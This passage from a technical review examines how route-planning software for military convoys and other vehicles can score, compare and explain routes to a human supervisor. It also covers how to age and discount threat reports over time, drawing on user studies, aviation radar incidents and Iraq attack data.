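Adding R, a very bad option, has sharply raised the scores of both P and Q, though nothing about either has changed. The gap between them is still 0.5, but Perelman and colleagues intend people to compare the scores by height, much as they would compare bars. P was 50 percent higher than Q before R was added and is now only 20 percent higher, so Q, a mediocre option, looks nearly as good as P, the best one.

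The formula also gives odd results with only two routes. If they cost the same, both score 2. As the second route gets worse, the first route's score also falls, reaching 1 when the second costs twice as much. It then rises to 2 when the second costs three times as much and 3 when it costs four times as much. A supervisor who remembers that the last mission's route scored 2 on bomb avoidance cannot tell whether today's score of 1.5 is better or worse. The formula doesn't keep the axis consistent from one use to the next, although the researchers stress that this is necessary because people will otherwise need extra time to read it and may misjudge the differences.

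A new route that is good on one criterion can do more damage, because it changes the gaps between the others as well. The display combines the scores on separate criteria into an overall score, though the note gives no rule for doing so. Suppose it simply adds them. P and Q have the exposures above, and use 16 and 10 units of fuel:

| Route | Bomb exposure | Fuel | Total with two routes | Total with three routes |
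|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 16 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Q | 15 | 10 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| S | 5 | 40 | – | 2.0 |

When the screen shows only Routes P and Q, Q is narrowly ahead. Adding Route S puts P ahead, even though S itself has the lowest total. S has half the exposure of the previous lowest route, so the difference in exposure between P and Q counts twice as much as before, while the difference in fuel counts the same.

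An overall score of this kind can also contradict the planner's recommendation. In the earlier comparison, Route A took 40 minutes with a 4 percent chance of loss, and Route B took 55 minutes with a 1 percent chance. Adding the display's scores for time and risk gives 1.6 for A and 4.3 for B. At a weight of 400 minutes, the planner recommends A, so the supervisor would see A recommended even though B has a much better score. The display would look the same if both risks were far smaller but in the same proportion, because the formula, like the federal rule on hazardous cargo, uses ratios.

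Simpler scales avoid some of these problems. Leaving out the second part of the formula would stop Route R from changing the other scores. A fixed scale would avoid more of the problems. If the designer sets 10 as the best possible exposure and 50 as the worst acceptable, P scores 100 and Q scores 87.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, whichever other routes are displayed. However, the designer's limits affect how large a difference looks. If the worst acceptable exposure were 20 instead of 50, Q would score 50.

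### Letting the supervisor set the trade-off

A supervisor who sees that the fastest route is too dangerous may want something in between. Several designs let the user adjust the balance. Cha and colleagues review a set by Shaikh and Goodrich, in which the user tells a robot how quickly, stealthily and safely to travel:

- In the palette version, each of the three words is a colour of paint, and the user mixes them.
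- In the slider version, each word has a slider. The three always add up to 100, so raising one lowers the others.
- In the prism version, the user moves a pointer over a coloured shape in which each point stands for a different mixture and its path.
- In the waypoint version, the user draws a path on the map, and the software shows how it compares with the best and worst possible paths for each word.

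Users found the palette the most appealing and the easiest to use, and the waypoint version the least. These preferences don't show which version leads people to better routes. The waypoint version is the only one of the four that starts from the user's own idea of a route, which it scores against fixed limits, and a preference study could easily miss this advantage. A supervisor who knows that a bridge is weak can't express that through a mixture of quick, stealthy and safe, but can draw a path around the bridge and see how the change affects the score.

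### More routes and more criteria

Displays like these are based on the assumption that people choose better when they can see several options, and some evidence supports it. Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) gave participants tasks with eight possible plans, each with its own points, time, fuel use and chance of detection. Participants saw one plan, four plans or all eight. They performed significantly worse with the single plan than with any of the other displays, and they also rated it significantly worse. The single plan was the one worth the most points, regardless of time, fuel use or chance of detection, so this result may partly reflect how the researchers chose it.

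Designers must also decide whether to rank the options. Roth and Schulte distinguish between planners that list alternatives without evaluating them, planners that narrow them to a selection, and planners that make a single proposal. A supervisor who gets an unranked list has to do all the comparing, but has no recommendation to rely on.

*The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015) studied choices from an unranked list of routes. Participants remotely guided a team of soldiers through a town. The simulation paused at ten points, and at each one the participant picked one of three routes to the next point. In the first experiment, the team had to arrive with at least 5 units of energy left, in as little time as possible. In the second, a robot joined the team and had to arrive with at least 10 units of battery and 10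 of fuel. Each experiment had 60 participants, split evenly between three displays. The simplest was a map with the routes coloured green, yellow or red by how much energy and time they took. The second added the exact figures and a bar graph. The third added another graph, which projected the totals for the rest of the mission if the participant kept choosing similar routes.

| Display | Total decision time without robot (s) | Total decision time with robot (s) | Missions failed with robot |
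|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured map | 85 | 92 | 12 of 20 |
| Map, figures and bar graph | 103 | 158 | 5 of 20 |
| Map, figures, bar graph and projection | 103 | 183 | 3 of 20 |

Without the robot, everyone succeeded, and the differences in time were small enough to be due to chance. With the robot, people who had the fuller displays took almost twice as long to decide but failed much less often. The extra time was worthwhile, at least in a simulation where they could decide at their own pace. The delay shrank with practice, and by the tenth choice all three groups were about equally quick. In a moving convoy with a 15-second limit, the first few choices could have gone badly.

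Most of the benefit came with the figures and the bar graph. The projection was the only forward-looking element, but most participants did not find it useful, and the difference between five failures and three is too small to mean much. Wright and colleagues suggest they may not have trained participants well enough to use it. Among participants with the projection, those who failed had spent longer deciding than those who succeeded. The coloured map may also have been an unfair comparison in the second experiment. By the researchers' description, its colours reflected energy and time, so they gave little help with the battery and fuel that participants were running out of.

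Adding criteria also changed which parts of the screen people relied on. When people had only energy and time to manage, about half of those with the bar graph named it as their main source. With the robot and the fullest display, people were split about evenly among four main sources. Some relied on the gauges showing what remained, which could not help them compare the routes ahead. Participants who failed were more likely to have relied on such unsuitable sources.

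People also did not give the criteria equal attention. Everyone protected the soldiers' energy, although nobody had told them that the soldiers mattered more. The soldiers finished with about 18 units of energy on average when they needed only 5, while every failed mission failed because the robot ran short of battery or fuel. Participants could have used some of the spare energy on routes that were easier on the robot, but a display with a bar for each resource does not make such a surplus obvious. Marking the minimum on each bar might have helped more than adding another graph.

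The fuller displays did not clearly raise trust either, although the researchers had expected them to. Participants' trust in the system afterwards depended largely on how much they had trusted automation beforehand. The study also leaves out an important part of a supervisor's task, because the software never recommended any of the three routes.

### Checking a recommendation against the figures

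*Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, 2022) tested recommendations for truck dispatching, varying the quality of the advice while keeping the criteria the same. The study recruited 247 people online to check plans that assigned ordinary, refrigerated and hazardous-goods trucks to delivery regions. The aim was to earn as much as possible, with each long-haul truck covering up to three adjoining regions and each short-haul truck up to two. Each participant worked through four maps with four planners, whose plans were worth 100, 80, 60 or 40 percent of the best possible result. A table gave the value of each region, so a careful beginner could find and correct the faults.

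Participants did significantly better when the plan was perfect than when it had any of the three levels of error. They trusted the worst planner less than the perfect one, and tended to rank the more accurate planners higher at the end. So they noticed that some of the advice was poor but did not fully correct it. Frame and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the plan in front of them, adjusting parts of it instead of looking for a better one.

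Anchoring is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because no group worked without a recommendation. People starting from an empty map might have done just as badly. The results do suggest that checking the plans added little. A participant who approved all four without checking them would have averaged 70 percent of the best possible result, while the actual averages on the four maps ranged from 72.5 to 76.9 percent, apparently on the same scale.

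People's trust in the advice was also only weakly related to its quality. Differences in planner accuracy explained between 1.5 and 6.5 percent of the variation in trust, depending on the map. Accuracy explained less than 4 percent of the variation in participants' own results on the first two maps and had no detectable effect on the last two. Trust fell during the session, however good the planner was. Participants who described themselves as familiar with algorithms or route planning trusted the planners more and performed worse. They were online volunteers rating their own experience, so the finding may not apply to professional dispatchers, but it gives no reason to assume that familiarity protects people from bad advice.

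The researchers also varied how they explained the planner's method at the start. Some participants got no explanation, and others got a written description, a flowchart or worked tables with notes. When everyone later saw all three explanations, 40 percent ranked the written one first, but in their comments the largest group favoured the tables. Participants rated the flowchart the hardest to understand. The paper does not report whether any explanation helped people find the errors. All three described how the planner worked in general, and none explained why it had sent a particular truck to one region when another would have earned more.

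## Explaining why one route was chosen over another

A contrastive explanation says why one option was chosen over another, which the general explanations in the truck experiment did not. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes Hilton's remark that every "why" question contains an implicit "rather than." A supervisor who asks why the convoy is leaving the main road wants to know why it isn't staying on it. Researchers call the recommended route the "fact" and the route the supervisor had in mind the "foil."

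An explanation is shorter when the question names the alternative that was not chosen (the foil). *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs a staff card to get coffee from an office kitchen. Asked why it picked up its own card, the agent has six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Asked why it took its own card instead of someone else's, it needs only two reasons, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated task plans, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length even as the full explanations grew.

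### Comparing the two routes

In the earlier example, the planner recommends Route B (55 minutes, 1 percent chance of loss) over Route A (40 minutes, 4 percent), with a risk weight of 1,000 minutes. Suppose the supervisor expected A. To make the example more concrete, suppose also that the routes share 25 minutes of safe road. A then follows the main road for 15 minutes past two suspected bombs, which contribute equally to its risk, while B takes a 30-minute detour. The software can explain its choice in five steps:

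1. Get the foil. The supervisor draws Route A or selects it on the map.
2. Work out its cost using the planner's own cost map and weight. A scores 80.8 and B scores 65.1.
3. Remove the shared road. This leaves 15 minutes of main road against 30 minutes of detour.
4. Compare the rest by criterion. B loses 15 minutes on time but gains the equivalent of about 31 on risk, so it wins by about 16.
5. Report the difference that decided the matter: "B avoids two suspected bombs on the main road. Chance of loss 1% instead of 4%. Takes 15 minutes longer."

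A supervisor deciding whether to overrule the planner needs to know how much longer the safer route takes. The last sentence of that message gives the extra time, but it is easy to leave out because the delay counts against the recommendation.

The first step can also go wrong if the software has to guess the foil. Winikoff tested explanations of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed answers from 104 people. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation there, probably because tossing the pancake had never occurred to them. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil. A convoy supervisor with 15 seconds to respond may not have time to draw a route, but the road the convoy is already on is a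 sensible default foil.

### The smallest change that would reverse the advice

A supervisor may also want to know how wrong the planner would have to be for Route A to be the better choice. The software can find out by changing one input at a time until the two totals are equal:

| Input | Break-even point | Sentence on the display |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | About 487 minutes, down from 1,000 | "A beats B if cutting risk by one percentage point is worth less than about 5 minutes (now 10)." |
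| A's loss probability | About 0.025, down from 0.04 | "A beats B if its chance of loss is below about 2.5% (now 4%)." |
| B's travel time | About 71 minutes, up from 55 | "A beats B if the detour takes about 16 minutes longer than planned." |

The first figure is the 15 minutes that A saves divided by 0.0308, the difference between the routes' logarithmic risk terms. For the second, A's risk cost has to fall from 40.8 to about 25, which corresponds to a loss probability of just under 0.025. The third is B's winning margin.

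Each sentence gives the supervisor something different to check. The weight is a judgement about priorities, which may be a commander's to make. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) addresses doubts about such priorities by having participants judge whether a delivery robot's route suited priorities that might differ from those used to plan it. The supervisor can check A's loss probability with whoever supplied the threat reports, and B's travel time against the state of the detour.

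The second sentence would be more useful if it gave the supervisor something to check. Few supervisors can judge whether a road's risk is 4 percent or 2.5 percent, but they can check a bomb report by radio. Removing either bomb from the map would lower A's risk to about 2 percent, so the display could read, "A beats B if either bomb report is false."

These break-even points can make a recommendation look more robust than it is, because each assumes that every other input is correct. If the detour takes 8 minutes longer than estimated and A's true loss probability is 3.2 percent, A is better by about half a minute, although neither error alone would come close to reversing the recommendation.

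The wording "A beats B" is also deliberate. Suppose the planner is also considering Route C, the earlier compromise of 50 minutes with a loss probability of 0.022. Its total is 72.2, so if B were delayed by 16 minutes, the planner would recommend C instead of A. A display that showed "A will be recommended" would be wrong. To support that wording, the software has to compare A with every possible route.

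### Finding the smallest change on a whole map

An ordinary planner takes the costs as given and looks for the best route. Inverse optimisation takes the route as given and looks for costs that would make it best. Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, apply this to maps made of polygons, each labelled as easy or hard terrain. Their software looks for the fewest labels it could change so that

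new cost of expected route ≤ new cost of r, for every other route r

The faster of the two methods adds alternative routes as needed instead of listing them all. It finds the best route on the current map, then looks for the fewest map changes that would make the expected route at least as good as that one. It then searches the altered map, and if another route is now best, it adds that route to the list and repeats. On a model of a university campus with 4,935 points, this took between one and four rounds and at most 1.6 seconds. An older method that tried altered maps one by one took 49 minutes to find an explanation with 14 changes, and more than an hour for longer ones.

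The result is a set of changes that someone has to put into words. *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems* (Alsheeb and Brandão, 2023) does this for streets in central London, using closures, one-way rules, congestion and speed limits. In one example, the software's explanation for not choosing a much more direct route was that one street was closed and another was one-way. The software can also explain why a route doesn't pass through a particular point, which is useful for a supervisor who has a bridge in mind but no complete route. This is harder because many routes pass through the point. In one case, using the shortest of them led to an explanation with 11 changes, while a wider search found an explanation with four.

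One reason in that shorter explanation was that a major street, the Strand, was not closed to traffic. This is correct, because closing the Strand would have helped make the requested route best. But few drivers would recognise it as a reason, which is a weakness of the method. Alsheeb and Brandão did not test their explanations on users.

Explanation speed matters if the supervisor has only seconds to decide. *Counterfactual Routing Using Integer Programming with Constraint Generation* (Vos and Lutz, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to explain wheelchair routes in Amsterdam. The software might explain, for example, that the user's route would have been best if a certain road were not a bicycle path. It took 9 seconds on average, while the next-fastest entry took almost two minutes. Vos and Lutz's software would be much slower if the user's route were far worse than the best one.

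The smallest change can also be less likely than a larger one. Suppose A would become the best route if one confirmed minefield were absent, or if two unconfirmed sightings were both false. A method that minimises the number of changes would choose the minefield. But if the minefield report has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and each sighting has an independent 50 percent chance, it is 25 times as likely that both sightings are false. Brandão and colleagues treat all changes as equal but say that their methods are easy to extend. A military version could penalise changes to doubtful reports less, so that the explanation shows the supervisor the planner's most probable mistake.

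Brandão and colleagues also tested whether explanations of this kind help people understand a map. They showed 19 people with experience of planning software pairs of routes and asked which was faster. After each answer, participants saw either the difference in travel time, one smallest-change explanation, or every explanation with an equally small change (up to 27). The median score was 80 percent with a single explanation and about 65 percent with either of the other two. Only 12 or 13 people saw each type, so the result is only suggestive, but it gives designers a reason to show one explanation rather than all of them.

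### When planner and supervisor have different maps

A supervisor may disagree with the planner because the two have different information. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the person's model of the world. The software compares its own model with its estimate of the person's model, then looks for the fewest corrections that would make its plan look best to the person too. Model reconciliation therefore gives the supervisor true facts that make the planner's route best, whereas the smallest-change method presents hypothetical changes to the facts that would make the supervisor's route best.

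Suppose the supervisor of the convoy has heard about neither bomb, and also doesn't know that roadworks have added 10 minutes to the detour. The planner knows all three facts. The table shows how the routes would look to the supervisor, using the planner's weight:

| Facts the supervisor has | Total for A | Total for B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 40.0 | 55.1 | A |
| First bomb | 60.4 | 55.1 | B |
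| First bomb and roadworks | 60.4 | 65.1 | A |
| Both bombs and roadworks | 80.8 | 65.1 | B |

Mentioning one of the bombs on route A is enough to justify recommending route B, and Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation. But if the supervisor later hears about the roadworks, A looks better again and the planner appears to have been wrong. An explanation that mentions both bombs still justifies B whatever the supervisor learns about the roadworks. Listing every difference between the routes would also work, but the supervisor would have more to read. Describing only the recommended route would be the worst choice, because the supervisor would be told only about the roadworks, which count against B.

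Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a follow-up, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, using a simulated search of a damaged building. In the first study, 22 people played the robot and justified a route by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Participants with no limit on how much to mark tended to include every difference, while those asked to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

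In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. But the corrections were always true, so the study does not show whether people would notice a bad route justified by a false report. Participants also asked for explanations about a third of the time when the route was already the best one on their own map. This suggests that they found it hard to work out the best route themselves, which the theory assumes they can do.

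The robot could also avoid having to explain by taking the route the commander expects, but in this study that roughly tripled the average plan cost, from 5.5 to 16.

In practice, the planner has no exact record of what is on the supervisor's mental map, although the 2017 paper assumes that it does. Software could record which reports it has displayed, but not which ones the supervisor noticed or remembers. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that a driver knows the roads but not today's traffic. Its software looks for a small set of delays that is enough on its own to justify the unusual route. In a Seattle example, it picks out heavy traffic on one bridge and ignores the city's other delays. The paper also describes a street fair 20 blocks away, outside the part of the map on the driver's screen. A driver who doesn't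 know about the fair may reject the detour and drive into the closed streets.

Sometimes, however, the supervisor has information the planner lacks, such as a report from headquarters that a bomb is gone. A message about that bomb still shows what the planner is relying on, even though it can't correct the supervisor's map. With the two bombs in the example, the message "A beats B if either bomb report is false" is even more useful, because the supervisor can see that one cancelled report is enough to justify refusing the detour.

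### Contrastive explanations for ship navigation

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive explanations with professional supervisors. In the study, a planner steers a ship around other vessels, and the supervisor either approves each manoeuvre or takes control. The planner scores possible courses and speeds on seven criteria, including collision risk, breaches of the international rules for preventing collisions, and departures from the planned course.

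The software compares the proposed manoeuvre with continuing on the original route and with the best manoeuvre of a different kind, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed. For each comparison, it finds the criterion on which the proposal has the greatest advantage, converts it into something a navigator would recognise, such as the closest distance to another ship or the number of a rule, and inserts it into a prepared sentence. The explanation leaves out any criterion on which the alternative is better.

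The display shows the proposed path in white, the alternative in orange and the original route in faint red. Dots along the white and orange paths are further apart where the ship would move faster. A table beside the map lists the course and speed for all three. The explanations appear below the table in tinted boxes, followed by details of nearby vessels.

Four experienced officers, all with management-level certificates, each watched four videos of a small, agile boat on a ferry route in calm weather. Two of the videos included one other vessel, and the other two included several. The other vessels kept to straight lines, and the planner knew their exact positions. The officers could pause and rewind before writing down their decision. Afterwards they rated the explanations from 0 to 10 on six questions and gave comments.

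| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| One vessel, head-on | 4 | 0 |
| One vessel, crossing | 4 | 0 |
| Two vessels, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| Two vessels, both crossing | 3 | 1 |

The officers generally rated the explanations as useful for supervision and for understanding the planner's reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide. The display lacked the electronic charts and radar plotting that navigators normally use.

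The explanations also appeared to add workload, but the evidence is thin. Jose and colleagues inferred this from a question about whether explanations affected the officers' ability to react quickly, not from a workload questionnaire or a second task. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could speed up reactions in encounters with several ships. The researchers suggest providing explanations on request. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative that the software compared with its recommendation, and one pointed out that navigators would rarely slow down, as the software's alternative did.

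Participants always had explanations, and the researchers did not score their decisions as right or wrong, so the study cannot show whether the explanations improved supervision. The researchers also acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect novelty. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a separate experiment on map navigation, gives another reason for caution about ratings. Its participants consistently found better explanations more helpful, but the extent to which these explanations shortened their paths varied from map to map.

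In the third encounter, the three officers who declined wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that broke one of the collision rules. The planner could not represent such an agreement, so an explanation based on its costs could not address their reason for refusing. A convoy supervisor who plans to ask another unit to clear the road would have the same problem.

### Describing the situation or steering the choice

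A descriptive display reports the situation ("two suspected bombs on the main road"), while a prescriptive display suggests a choice ("take the detour"). *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) tested both types in an online game where 180 participants had to shoot down missiles aimed at cities and ignore harmless ones. The study included one display of each type for each of the three levels of the SAT model, and 30 participants used each display.

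The table shows how scores changed from a session with no help to one with the display alone. The hit rate is the share of threatening missiles that participants hit, and precision is the share of their hits that were on threatening missiles.

| SAT level | Display | Type | Change in hit rate | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shapes marking threats | Prescriptive | −0.01 | −0.01 |
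| 1 | Numbers showing priority | Descriptive | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| 2 | Squares sized by priority | Prescriptive | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 2 | Paths of missiles | Descriptive | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| 3 | Planned order of targets | Prescriptive | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| 3 | Graph of team performance | Descriptive | 0.00 | +0.02 |

Daronnat and colleagues conclude that people did better with descriptive displays, although they write the opposite in one sentence of their discussion. The precision figures support this conclusion at all three levels, but the largest gain in hit rate came from a prescriptive display. They report no overall test comparing the two types. The classification is also debatable, since the "descriptive" priority numbers indicated which missiles to shoot. They also conclude that descriptive displays increased mental effort, but the workload scores did not differ significantly.

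The missile paths are probably the closest parallel for route planning. They let players work out for themselves which missiles mattered, much as a map of reported bombs lets a supervisor judge a detour. A contrastive explanation falls somewhere between the two types, because it describes facts that the software selected to support its recommendation.

### When a convincing explanation supports a bad route

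A fluent explanation may persuade the supervisor even when the route is wrong. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation that a language model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

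The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. They made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, people became more biased towards accepting the AI's advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may even have made them worse at this.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. When those without AI experience had chosen correctly and the AI disagreed, they switched to the wrong answer 73.3 percent of the time after reading a text explanation. But explanations do not always change decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users looked at the explanations and valued them, yet accepted recommendations about as often as before.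 The researchers concluded that people treated the explanations as reassurance rather than as evidence to weigh. Winikoff found that contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, but not significantly more than no explanation.

Explanations that cite specific facts are easier to check than persuasive prose, but they repeat any errors in the cost map. If the map still shows two bombs that engineers have cleared, the explanation from the five-step procedure will be that B avoids two suspected bombs. This is an accurate account of why the planner chose B, even though B is the wrong choice. A smallest-change sentence offers some protection because it states what would make the advice wrong. Neither Brandão and colleagues nor Jose and colleagues tested whether such a sentence helps people reject bad routes. An experiment could test this by giving good and bad routes equally fluent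 explanations and counting incorrect acceptances and incorrect rejections separately.

Designers can also limit how persuasive the wording is. They can use prepared sentences, like those in the ship study, that contain only the planner's own figures and facts. A language model writing freely can make a small advantage sound decisive, or add a plausible reason that was not in the planner's calculation.

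## How the age of a threat report should be calculated and shown

A threat report describes a road as it was when someone last looked at it. On its way to the supervisor's map, the report may pass through several people and computers, and each may stamp it with a different time. Suppose that gunmen take up a position beside Route A, the faster road in the earlier examples. At noon, their icon on the map could have any of four ages:

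| What the stamp records | Time | Age at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Event: the gunmen arrive | 07:00 | 5 hours |
| Observation: a drone's camera picks them up | 09:00 | 3 hours |
| Report: the message reaches the convoy | 11:00 | 1 hour |
| Display: the map last refreshes | 11:59 | 1 minute |

All four times are accurate, but only the observation time shows how long the gunmen have had to move since anyone last saw them. Often nobody knows when they arrived. The report time helps show how long the message took to arrive, and the refresh time shows only that the data link is working. If the map displays only "updated 11:59", a supervisor could easily mistake a three-hour-old sighting for a current one.

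The age should restart when someone sees the gunmen again, but not when someone forwards the original sighting.

### Radar images that looked a minute old

Pilots of small aircraft have had this problem with weather. Many cockpits display images from NEXRAD, the US network of ground weather radars. A service provider combines scans from many radars into one image, called a mosaic, and sends it to the aircraft. The age on the screen is the time since the provider made the mosaic, so the radar data is always older than the age shown.

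In June 2012, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued a safety alert warning that weather radar images in the cockpit can be older than the age on the display. The difference can be as much as 20 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a 2011 crash near Bryan, Texas. Gaps that long are not typical, but the alert cited two fatal crashes in which images marked as one minute old were five to eight minutes behind the weather, according to ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar*. In one of them, the image showed severe weather about 7 miles from the base where the pilot was trying to land, when it was already crossing the base.

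The warning did not end such accidents. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2023) on a 2020 crash near Bishop, Georgia, describes a pilot approaching a line of rain showers. An air traffic controller offered a heading around the heavier rain, but the pilot preferred a gap he thought he could fly straight through. The newest image he could have seen before turning was stamped 16:24, six minutes earlier, and the investigators estimated that it lagged the radar scan by 6 to 12 minutes. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* gives the line's speed as 25 knots, enough to move it about 4 nautical miles in 10 minutes. New showers were also filling the gaps, so the pilot could not have corrected the image just by allowing for the line's movement.

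*Effect of Age of Radar Information on Pilot's Weather Related Judgment* (Hua, 2014) reviews earlier experiments in which pilots knew at the start of a flight that their radar images were 7 to 14 minutes old, but soon treated them as live. Two pilots said the images were real time compared with a pre-flight chart that could be hours old. A supervisor who planned the mission from last night's intelligence might likewise treat a sighting from this morning as current.

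Software can at least record the different times separately. Cursor on Target is a message format for telling other systems what is where, and when. According to *The Developer's Guide to Cursor on Target* (Butler, 2005), more than a hundred military systems could use it by 2005. In the version that the *CoT Domain Model* documents, each message includes the time it was generated and the start and end of the period when it is valid. Systems that relay the message are also expected to add their own time stamps. None of the basic fields is specifically for the time of observation, although a sender could use the start time for it. The latest message about an object replaces all earlier ones, so if a system gives an old sighting a new time when forwarding it, that sighting could overwrite a more recent one.

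### Making old reports count for less

Once the planner has the observation time, it can reduce the weight of a report as it ages. A simple formula is:

p(t) = b + (p₀ − b) × 2^(−t/H)

Here p₀ is the loss probability when someone observes the threat, and t is the time since then. The half-life H is the time the extra risk from the report takes to halve. The standing risk b is the risk on the road when nobody has reported anything recently.

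Suppose the gunmen give Route A its usual loss probability of 4 percent, the standing risk is zero and the half-life is 3 hours, a figure assumed for illustration. Route B's 1 percent is a standing risk that does not change. With time and risk weighted as before, the totals are:

| Age of sighting | A's loss probability | Total for A | Total for B | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 4.0% | 80.8 | 65.1 | B |
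| 1 hour | 3.2% | 72.3 | 65.1 | B |
| 4 hours | 1.6% | 56.0 | 65.1 | A |
| 6 hours | 1.0% | 50.1 | 65.1 | A |

The recommendation changes from B to A when the sighting is about 2.1 hours old, even if no new report arrives. A planner that counts age from the 09:00 observation would switch at about 11:05, five minutes after the message reaches the convoy. One that counts from the time of report would recommend B until about 13:05. One that counts from the last refresh would recommend B indefinitely, because each refresh would reset the age to zero.

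A standing risk of zero is hard to defend here. After six hours, the planner would rate road A, where someone saw gunmen, as safer than detour B only because nobody had looked at A since. If A has the same 1 percent standing risk as B, the planner switches to A after about 3.1 hours. If A's standing risk is above about 2.5 percent, the planner never recommends A, however old the sighting is. A designer could estimate the standing risk, b, from losses on similar roads during periods without reports.

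The choice of half-life matters just as much. With no standing risk, the recommendation changes after about 0.69 half-lives, which is 42 minutes if H is one hour and a little over four hours if H is six hours. Two planners with the same reports and the same weight on risk, but with these different half-lives, could therefore recommend different roads for about three and a half hours.

The formula also assumes that a threat is equally likely to leave in any hour, however long it has been there. That is reasonable when nobody knows the enemy's plans, but it would be wrong for a checkpoint that always closes at dusk, where a fixed expiry time would work better.

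### Bombs, patrols and drones

A buried bomb stays where it is until someone clears it or sets it off, while a patrol may leave within the hour and a drone within minutes. The half-lives in this table are invented, but they show how much the difference matters:

| Threat | Half-life | Extra risk left after 15 minutes | After 1 hour | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buried bomb | 7 days | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91% |
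| Patrol on foot | 30 minutes | 71% | 25% | Almost none |
| Drone | 5 minutes | 13% | 0.02% | Almost none |

A planner that used the patrol's half-life for every threat would send the convoy over a bomb reported that morning, while one that used the bomb's half-life would avoid places for days after a drone had flown over them. The table also shows that a 15-minute error in the time stamp makes almost no difference to the estimate for a bomb but changes the estimate for a drone by a factor of eight.

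Patrols and drones move, so as a sighting ages, the calculation should raise the risk nearby as well as lower it at the place of the sighting. A patrol walking at 5 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 20 square kilometres. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour could cover the same distance in two and a half minutes.

As a sighting of a moving threat ages, the planner can lower and widen the threat's peak on the cost map. In the earlier smoothing example, the cost was 20 at the threat and σ, which sets how far the cost spreads, was 15 metres. Doubling σ to 30 metres and cutting the peak to 5 keeps the total cost the same but raises the cost 45 metres away from 0.2 to 1.6. A road that was clear of the patrol an hour ago may now be a worse choice than the place where someone saw the patrol.

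A drone sighting may also mean that the drone's operators are working in the district. The planner could then use a half-life of minutes for the drone's position and a half-life of hours or days for a smaller rise in risk across the whole district.

### Estimating half-lives from attack records

Records from the Iraq war give some idea of how long the risk of attack stays high after an incident. In *Space Time Dynamics of Insurgent Activity in Iraq*, Townsley, Johnson and Ratcliffe (2008) analysed 916 roadside-bomb incidents from February to April 2004. They paired every incident with every other, about 419,000 pairs in all, and grouped the pairs by how far apart the two incidents were in distance and time. They then shuffled the dates among the incidents 999 times to see how many close pairs would occur by chance. This method accounts for some places always being more dangerous than others.

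The risk of another attack was highest within 1 kilometre and 2 days of an earlier one. The analysis used no interval shorter than 2 days and left out pairs of attacks that occurred on the same day or at exactly the same place. The result supports giving extra weight to recent attacks nearby, but it can't show whether the risk halves in 3 hours or 30.

Lewis, Mohler and colleagues, in *Self-Exciting Point Process Models of Civilian Deaths in Iraq*, estimated a rate of decline directly. They fitted records of violent incidents from 2003 to 2007 with a model in which the attack rate is

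rate = background + k × Σ w × exp(−w × days since each earlier attack)

This has the same shape as the ageing formula, with a background level and an extra part that shrinks exponentially. The constant k is the average number of further attacks that each one triggers, and 1/w is the average delay before they occur. Multiplying that delay by 0.693 gives the half-life. These are the values from the best-fitting model for each place:

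| Place | Incidents | Average delay (days) | Half-life (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Najaf | 149 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Karkh (Baghdad) | 2,278 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Fallujah | 501 | 17 | 12 |
| Mosul | 1,300 | 41 | 28.5 |

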